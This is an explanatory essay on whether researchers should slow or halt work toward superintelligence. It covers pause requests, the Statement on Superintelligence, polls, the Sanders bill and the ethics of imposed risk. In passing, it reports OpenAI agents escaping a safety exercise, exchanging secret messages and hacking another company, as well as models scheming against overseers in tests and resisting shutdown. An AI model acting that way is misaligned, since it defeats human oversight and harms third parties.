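# Should AI Researchers Hold Back from Building Superintelligence Until Society Is Ready?

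## What are AI researchers being asked to do?

Since 2023, critics of the AI industry have asked the people who build its most capable systems to hold back, and by 2026 some of those people had begun to ask it of one another. The requests range from giving up a job to supporting a law that would halt the whole field. Behind most of them stands the prospect of superintelligence: AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, so a machine that surpassed everyone at such activities could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good's passage opens Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have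 both predicted superintelligence within years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They first train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its general knowledge. Later training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

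Capabilities research directly aims to make models more powerful, for instance by finding a better pretraining method. Safety research aims to make them reliable, understandable and controllable. Much of it concerns alignment, the effort to give a model the goals its developers intended. People disagree about where the boundary between capabilities and safety research lies, and some of the requests made of researchers depend on that boundary.

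Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and trains its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. On a fixed test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude went from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People were still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

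METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

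### Why some builders fear catastrophe, and why others doubt it

People who fear superintelligence think it is possible because nothing known about intelligence limits it to the human level. They think it may come soon because automated AI development would let each generation of models speed up work on the next. It may also have goals that nobody intended, since developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. Training adjusts the model's weights until its behaviour scores well, and quite different goals could produce the same good scores. If a system with the wrong goals were also far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

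Some people at the labs hold a version of this view. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing all humans could exceed 10 percent over the next decade, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful and believes careful building can make the risks very small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he listed loss of control among the risks, alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and argued that capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

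Dan Williams, who writes on philosophy and AI, breaks the outlook down into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of society in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Each combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, which helps sort the doubters, since some may accept the direction but reject the speed. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects nearly all of it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that many key innovations are missing that larger language models will not supply. He considers talk of models programming their own successors a 1960s trope that lets people avoid technical argument. His point about missing knowledge is fair, but his dismissal of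 self-programming has aged badly, since one lab's model now writes most of its code.

A more technical doubt concerns the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, argues that an intelligence explosion has three requirements: the loop must close, each cycle must produce a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not reduce the gains. It predicts that friction will break these assumptions and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, even as it destabilises societies.

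Some evidence supports the doubt about closing the loop. The research group Epoch AI tested whether frontier models could, unaided, discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best efforts achieved 15 percent of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's agents did far better on a safety research problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the measured gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. *AI agents ace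 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. A good deal of AI research is therefore already automated, but some parts, including coming up with ideas, are not.

The best-known alternative to the superintelligence outlook is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world but were still tools. They contrast this view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan denied being an AI sceptic and said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

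In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani in November, Kapoor and Narayanan move further towards the other side (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. But they dispute that capability alone sets the pace of change. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years, and organisations adapt only as fast as the people in them. They would therefore focus on society's resilience and treat alignment as one defence among many. They also complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' view of AI as all-powerful, and so see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people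 safe.

That complaint applies to most of the requests, since most are to slow capabilities. It is strongest for harms that spread through adoption, such as job losses, because institutions do slow adoption. It is weaker for loss of control, because a system that its developers no longer controlled would not have to wait for hospitals or regulators.

### How the requests differ

A plea to an engineer and a bill before a legislature may have the same motive but little else in common. For each, it helps to identify who it is addressed to, what action it calls for, how long that action would last, and what would end it.

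An individual can quit, refuse some tasks, or speak out, and people can speak out whether they leave or stay. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, key colleagues who stayed endorsed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A company can stop training, postpone it, or keep a finished model away from certain uses. Only a state can set binding rules for every developer in its territory.

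A pause is a temporary stop to training or deploying more powerful models that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A conditional pause is a promise to stop if specified others stop too. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of development across all leading developers, without necessarily stopping it. A pause with an end date can run out before anyone has learned anything, while one that depends on a condition may never end and needs someone to judge whether the condition has been met. The 2023 open letter that Sinha (2026) recalls in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* called for a pause of at least six months. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

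Conditions can also determine when a stop begins. Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it failed to control the risks, but it removed that pledge in February 2026, as The Korea Times noted. It now has a narrower measure, an experimental waiting period that Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Legislators in Washington have sought to suspend AI progress until federal oversight exists, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

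Two posts on the web forum LessWrong address individuals: Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023) and the blunter *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit*.

| Request | Addressee | Act | Duration | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | People who push capabilities for their own sake | Stop that work | Temporary, no date | Builders understand what they are doing |
| *Please quit* | Any employee of an AI lab | Resign | Open | Nothing stated |
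| A reply to *Please quit* | Lab employees together | Strike for a switch to safety research | Indefinite | A solution to alignment |
| Open letter of 2023 | AI labs | Pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | A date |
| Waiting period in Lotz | Anthropic, by its own choice | Keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research | 14 days per model | A date |
| Legislation in The Straits Times | The US federal government | Suspend AI progress | Open | Federal oversight |
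| Statement on Superintelligence | Society at large | Prohibit building superintelligence | Open | Scientific agreement on safety and public support |

### Soares's request

Nate Soares called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked everyone who does it directly, and for its own sake, to stop. At the time, he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. He suggested that they instead try to find out why modern AI systems work as well as they do, preferably among colleagues who promise not to use their insights to advance the frontier before they understand it. He thinks people must eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, but expects it to kill everyone if it comes before its builders understand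 what they are doing.

The request has a large exemption. A commenter asked Soares whether researchers should drop a plan that would bring AGI closer if it failed, but would take the field a tenth of the way to a safe version if it worked, and might also give regulators clear evidence of danger. Soares replied that he would weigh some of these tradeoffs differently, but that his request was for people who directly and deliberately advance capabilities, not for those who do alignment work and occasionally, with regret, advance capabilities as a side effect.

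One reader who was looking for work asked which jobs Soares's request ruled out. It clearly excluded research on GPT-5, but the reader was unsure about web design at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a smaller, less advanced company, or a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Another commenter suggested that people could build applications of existing AI but should not take supporting roles at companies that advance the frontier. This rule is workable, but it is stricter than Soares's request because it also covers people who don't work on models.

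A sharper objection came from a commenter who argued that no reader would think the request applied to them, because they would all see any harm they did as a regrettable side effect. Someone replied, correctly, that many people regard faster capabilities as a benefit and don't regret them. But Anthropic's account of its strategy has since strengthened the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes drawing rivals towards responsible practices by example, says that this works better from the lead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A pretraining engineer who accepts that strategy directly advances capabilities, but does so for the sake of safety. Soares's wording leaves it unclear whether the request applies to her. One commenter worried that his qualifications would give people a handy rationalisation.

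Other critics attacked the distinction itself. One argued that tools for revealing what a model computes internally help safety researchers look for danger, but are also debugging tools, which speed up engineering everywhere. A sceptic demanded a single major advance that such tools had decisively influenced, and proposed measuring whether an intervention improves a model's general ability or its score on a safety test. Someone then offered Hyena Hierarchy, a design for handling much longer texts. Its paper cites this kind of research, but a citation is weak evidence of decisive influence. The proposed measurement would also miss what another lab may later build with the insight, because it only covers a technique's effect on the model being tested.

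Automated AI development makes safety work even harder to separate from capabilities work, because the same agents can run experiments for both. Anthropic's waiting period applies Soares's distinction to the work a model does. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, so someone there will have to decide which projects count as such research.

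Two more commenters thought the request futile or harmful. One asked why it should have any effect, given that China exists. The other argued that holding AI back is what's antisocial, because it prolongs human misery that a powerful technology could end. Soares also wants AGI built, but he and this critic disagree about how likely haste is to kill everyone. A reader who puts that chance near zero has no reason to accept the misery. A third critic disputed the aim, arguing that what matters is for alignment to advance faster than capabilities, so work that helps both may be worth doing if it helps alignment more.

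### "Please quit"

*Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* asks employees of Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Meta and others to resign whatever their role, so safety researchers would have to leave too. It tells them that they are clever enough to see through their employers' promises and their own self-deceit, and that the disaster will not happen if they quit. It also provides a two-sentence resignation letter and offers to help them find another job.

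The promise is false for a single reader, as the first reply pointed out. A worried employee who quits will probably be replaced by someone who is almost as good at capabilities research and cares less about the danger, so humanity may do better if the employee stays until many colleagues are ready to press for a pause. In response, the post's defender proposed a strike instead of resignation, and then a union, arguing that a walkout by expensive researchers would draw intense media coverage and that firing them would look terrible. Another participant expected that strikers would lose their jobs, at least for now, and feared that a union might put salaries ahead of survival.

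A commenter also objected to the post's tone. Telling people that they already agree and are lying to themselves, the commenter wrote, assumes that the right course is obvious and that the listeners are deceiving themselves, and often neither is true. The commenter compared this to a believer telling atheists that they secretly know God exists. Soares makes no such claim about his readers. He states what he believes and what he wants from them, so someone who thinks he is wrong about the danger can refuse without first having to defend their own sincerity.

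By December 2026, AI industry leaders have also called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to pace it, and that OpenAI also wants pacing. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, but no frontier lab has stopped development.

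## Which changes in society would have to come first?

The best-known answer is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the Statement in its newsletter.

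Even signatories differ on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Others have since proposed further conditions, about jobs, wealth, political power and the government's ability to supervise AI companies. A condition is of little use unless someone can tell when society has met it, so it matters who would certify it and what they would measure. It also matters whether society could meet the condition without first building superintelligence, and whether opponents could use it to block superintelligence permanently.

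### Scientific consensus

The Statement doesn't specify who would certify the consensus. A survey of AI researchers, a vote of national academies and an international panel like the one on climate change could each produce a different result, because they would count different people. Experts also disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, as well as how risky it would be. Cal Newport doubts that anyone can build it, so he would find it hard to affirm that it will be done safely.

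The wording also requires more than a safe design. A consensus that superintelligence *will be done* safely is a prediction about the people who build it, so it would have to cover whether companies will use the safe method when a faster one is available.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, doubts that scientists could reach such a consensus under a prohibition. In an exchange included in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He was troubled by the idea of waiting "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. The worry is that the evidence of safety comes from experiments on increasingly strong systems, and a ban might stop those experiments.

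Another participant replied that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would have developers reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. That is the more workable reading, and it wouldn't block development permanently, as a demand for proof would. But scientists can only estimate the risk, and they have no special authority to decide how much of it is acceptable.

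Weaker systems can supply some of the evidence if the results carry over to stronger ones, but they don't always. Anthropic's agents found a method for supervising a stronger model, and it carried over poorly even to today's full-sized models.

### What would count as public buy-in?

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 percent either wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI or wanted developers to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible".

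The 64 percent combines two different answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said superintelligence should never be built, and 34 percent said it should be built only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Neither answer mentions public buy-in, so the figure does not measure support for the Statement itself.

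FLI describes the 5 percent as supporters of the status quo, which also favors its case. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts 16 percent in a "bought in" category that also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. The 16 percent figure is arguably a better measure of support for the status quo. When FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he counted everyone outside the 5 percent, including the rest of the "bought in" group and the undecided.

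If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was controllable, and all of the 34 percent who were waiting for this believed them, they and the 16 percent already in favour would make up half the public. The pollster classed another 16 percent as ambiguous, and if they all agreed too, support would reach 66 percent. A simple majority is therefore possible, a two-thirds majority is borderline, and a three-quarters majority would require some of the "never" group to change their minds. The Statement doesn't define which of these would count as "strong" buy-in. These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that everyone waiting for scientific confirmation would believe it, and one adult in five told the pollster that they trust nobody for guidance on AI safety.

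Who informs the public also matters. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Many researchers do think so, but respondents weren't told that others disagree.

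By one measure, better-informed people were more cautious. Among those who scored high on a quiz about current AI capabilities, 72 percent were "not bought in", compared with 49 percent of low scorers. However, the quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had followed alarming news about AI would tend to score higher. By contrast, 46 percent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. So did 52 percent of people who work in AI, although the approach they supported most was slow, heavily regulated development. Some respondents evidently supported both, which suggests that support for a single proposal is a poor guide to what people would choose.

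Later polls show that people's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC survey that the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

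| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on systems stronger than today's, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on stronger systems | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
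| AI Policy Institute, June | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC in Fortune, October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

In an AI Policy Institute survey, likely voters strongly preferred a ban on stronger AI systems to no regulation, but strongly preferred mandatory standards to a ban. The survey covered only 1,007 people, from panels that people choose to join, but sampling error doesn't explain a gap that large. Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative included safety rules, even though the wording of the ban stayed the same. Whoever writes the question therefore strongly influences whether a poll shows public support.

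Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the most common wish seems to be for slower and safer development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

All these polls are American, but superintelligence would affect everyone. The Statement doesn't say whether people in India or Nigeria must also buy in. Even within one country, opinion differs by age. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters over 64 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35, who would live with the results for longer.

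When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators highest. Technology companies came fourth overall, although respondents with low quiz scores ranked them first. Much of the public would apparently hand the decision back to experts, so the second condition partly depends on the first.

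Companies might also manufacture buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" because people would otherwise get angry and stop it. People could also seem to consent when they are only resigned, since 67 percent of adults expect someone to develop superhuman AI whatever they think of it.

One of Mowshowitz's readers feared the opposite, that the public would never agree. The reader asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had met the Statement's criteria, and called them an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. But societies rarely asked people about those technologies in advance, so nobody knows how they would have voted. Medicines are a better precedent. The public doesn't vote on each new drug, but it mostly accepts a regulator's decisions, and about three-quarters of FLI's respondents wanted AI regulated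 in a similar way.

For the condition to be usable, the question, the electorate and the required majority would have to be set before anyone knew the result, and voters would need information from people with no stake in it. The condition could then be unmet today but met later. Even a large majority would not settle the question of individual consent, which is whether a majority may accept a deadly risk on behalf of people who refuse it.

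### The Sanders bill and the capacity to oversee AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Sanders' office, the bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

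The pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, names no finding, vote or date that would lift the ban on superintelligence, and press accounts of the bill as introduced don't mention one either. A later Congress would have to repeal or amend the law. Someone could therefore sign the Statement and still oppose the bill, because scientific consensus and public support would not be enough to end the ban.

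The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary from Sanders and Casar includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as AI that could disempower humanity. Stan reports that the later bill text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which is narrower than the summary's definition but still broader than the Statement's. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition could cover a model that people were already using, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

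The pause could also become permanent because of the range of systems the bill bans. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The AI Policy Institute notes that frontier models have already schemed against their overseers in controlled tests. Unless the department read "deceive" narrowly, the most capable models could remain illegal long after it had hired its staff and written its rules.

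Politics would affect the timing as well. Staffing a department depends on the president and Congress, so an administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. One that wanted to win a race would be more likely to fill them quickly and write weak rules, and Roll Call quotes Donald Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This is hypothetical for now, since the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors and withheld its support, asking for a more measured approach.

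The pause rests on a sensible condition, that the government should be able to supervise AI before companies make it more powerful. The department would review companies' plans before development and approve systems before release. Casar argues that no other industry sets its own risk tolerance. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but each company would have decided for itself whether that had happened.

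Oversight and security are the easiest of the proposed conditions to measure. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and hacked another company. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Inspectors could stage similar breaches and time how long a lab takes to notice. They could also test whether outsiders can shut a model down and whether skilled thieves can steal its weights. All of these tests are possible with existing systems. The 10^25 computing threshold is a cruder measure, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

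But a lab that can contain today's models may fail to contain one that can find security flaws the inspectors missed. A certificate based on today's models would be good evidence that the lab can contain the next, slightly stronger system, but weak evidence that it can contain superintelligence.

### Work, wealth and influence

Sanders set out economic conditions in a separate Senate bill in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws to prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth with the public and require government approval of AI products before release. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and local communities could reject them. Even after Congress passed these laws, the moratorium would continue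 unless one of them expressly ended it.

Congress would be certifying its own laws based on what they promise, before anyone could see the results. Congress could pass such laws without superintelligence. But a requirement to "prevent job displacement", taken literally, could block AI permanently, because useful automation nearly always displaces someone. Measuring whether displaced people keep their income would be fairer and easier.

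Sanders has also proposed a source for that income. His June bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund worth an estimated 7 trillion dollars, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The fund would pay citizens annual dividends. Split among roughly 340 million Americans, it would hold about 20,000 dollars per person, and a payout of 4 percent would give each person around 800 dollars a year, which would not replace a wage. The shares might be worth far more if AI took over most work, but people would then depend on a fund untested under those conditions. Workers in other countries who lost their jobs to American AI would receive nothing.

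*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes another problem that money would not solve. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and votes and consumer choices have less influence. These effects can reinforce one another because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. The paper argues that people could permanently lose control of their future in this way, even if no AI system rebels.

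A public fund might help or hurt here. Under Sanders's plan, an independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, giving the public a say in how the companies behave. But a state funded by AI profits would need its citizens' labour less, much as some oil states do. In the FLI poll, 65 percent of Americans surveyed called the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it.

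This worry is hard to turn into a condition that anyone could certify. Economists can track how much national income goes to workers, and researchers could count how many important decisions people still make themselves. But there is no obvious level at which people's influence is secure, so a requirement to protect it first could delay superintelligence forever. A ban on superintelligence also wouldn't prevent the problem, because ordinary AI could displace enough people to cause it. This condition works better as a standing limit on how companies and governments use AI than as a prerequisite for building superintelligence.

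### Would a ban need a world government?

More broadly, Ball objects to prohibition itself. He called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, without global coordination, someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Coordination strong enough to stop everyone would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he considers worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the argument and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

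Mowshowitz replied that these are not the only two choices, and that nobody will find a third if people may not even say they oppose the first. He sees the Statement as a way to create common knowledge of how many people object, and thinks detailed policy can come later. He also argued that if refusing to ban superintelligence means building it as soon as possible, then that is a policy too, and people wouldn't feel good about signing it either. Even if the only choices were a powerful global body and a technology likely to kill everyone, he wouldn't understand why anyone would choose the technology.

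Others defended the Statement by analogy. Tegmark said people were right to demand a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that governments can enforce child labour laws much more easily than a ban on superintelligence, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what superintelligence would be. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the Statement to early calls for the abolition of slavery and asked why the enforcement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing.

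Mowshowitz is right that someone can oppose building superintelligence without endorsing a world government. But he doesn't describe a method of enforcement, and Ball's demand for one is reasonable once the opposition becomes law. The Sanders bill is more modest than the design Ball fears. It combines a national ban with treaties and export controls, and creates no global authority. Whether it could stop a determined rival abroad depends on verification and treaty design.

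Part of Mowshowitz's defence has also weakened. In 2025 he could point out that the Statement's loudest critics thought superintelligence was years away, so a reasonable ban would hardly affect them for the time being. Now that models write most of one lab's code, it is harder to distinguish an ordinary model from one that could lead directly to superintelligence.

### Can society get ready in advance?

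Some people think trying to prepare first is a mistake, because societies adapt to a technology by living with it. OpenAI has long defended its releases this way. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. On this view, society would be no better prepared at the end of a prohibition than at the start, because nobody would have had stronger systems to learn from.

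The events of 2026 lend this some support. Sanders cited the accidental attack by OpenAI's agents when he announced his bill, after years of theoretical warnings had failed to prompt such action. In the same month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

Society will fail to adapt if change comes faster than it can respond. According to the AI Policy Institute, the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. At the slower rate, it would grow about elevenfold during a single two-year Congress. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster. Britain took most of the nineteenth century to develop its factory laws, and would have had about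 a decade if industrialization had moved ten times faster.

A society can learn only from mistakes it survives. It can fix retraining schemes, school policies and most safety rules after they fail, but it might not get a second attempt if it lost control of a superintelligence. Adapting as AI advances works best when each system is only a little stronger than the last, and automated AI development could make the steps much larger.

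The argument therefore supports pacing development in short steps, with enough time between them. A lab would train a stronger system only after outsiders had shown that they could find and contain the current one's failures. Even OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice an attack, which suggests that nobody can do this reliably yet.

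## May builders put everyone at risk without their consent?

Frontier labs are building stronger systems before society has met any of these conditions. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that this is morally impermissible unless the labs can give meaningful guarantees that their systems won't one day kill everyone. His argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the risk is substantial, the people who bear it never agreed to it, and whoever creates a danger has to show that it is small.

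### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5.

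Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Altman. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. AI puts 8 billion lives at risk instead of four. And the driver at least asks. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's, but the second is less clear-cut because AI's benefits are larger too. Even in the car, a passenger having a heart attack might tell the driver to jump. The example shows that a trivial gain can't justify a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, but it leaves open what a very large gain could justify.

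Häggström's argument also works better against building superintelligence, which by definition would outperform the people overseeing it, than against each new chatbot, including GPT-5. He puts the current risk from AI well into double digits, but most of that presumably comes from systems nobody has built yet. He answers that nobody knows in advance which model will be powerful enough to take over, so developers should assume it is the next one. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger models, and none has taken over.

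### How much risk is acceptable?

Häggström would accept very small risks, such as a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash. He notes that even crossing a street carries some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. The acceptable limit must therefore be above 10^-30.

One way to look for it is to calculate expected deaths, by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive:

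10^-6 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

That is a lot of deaths for one product. Counting future people raises the figure to 10 billion, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth.

Decision theorists dispute whether such calculations are a good guide when the probability is tiny. A large enough stake can outweigh any probability, so the result can depend on the least likely outcomes, which people know least about. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space colonies and digital minds, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10^-30. By that reasoning, even crossing a street would be too risky. Pascal's Wager similarly argues that even a slim chance of eternal reward makes belief in God worthwhile. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight without treating them as proof, and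 he considers future generations an impractical detour. The dispute matters much less at the risk levels that people in the industry discuss, such as 10 percent, which would mean 800 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

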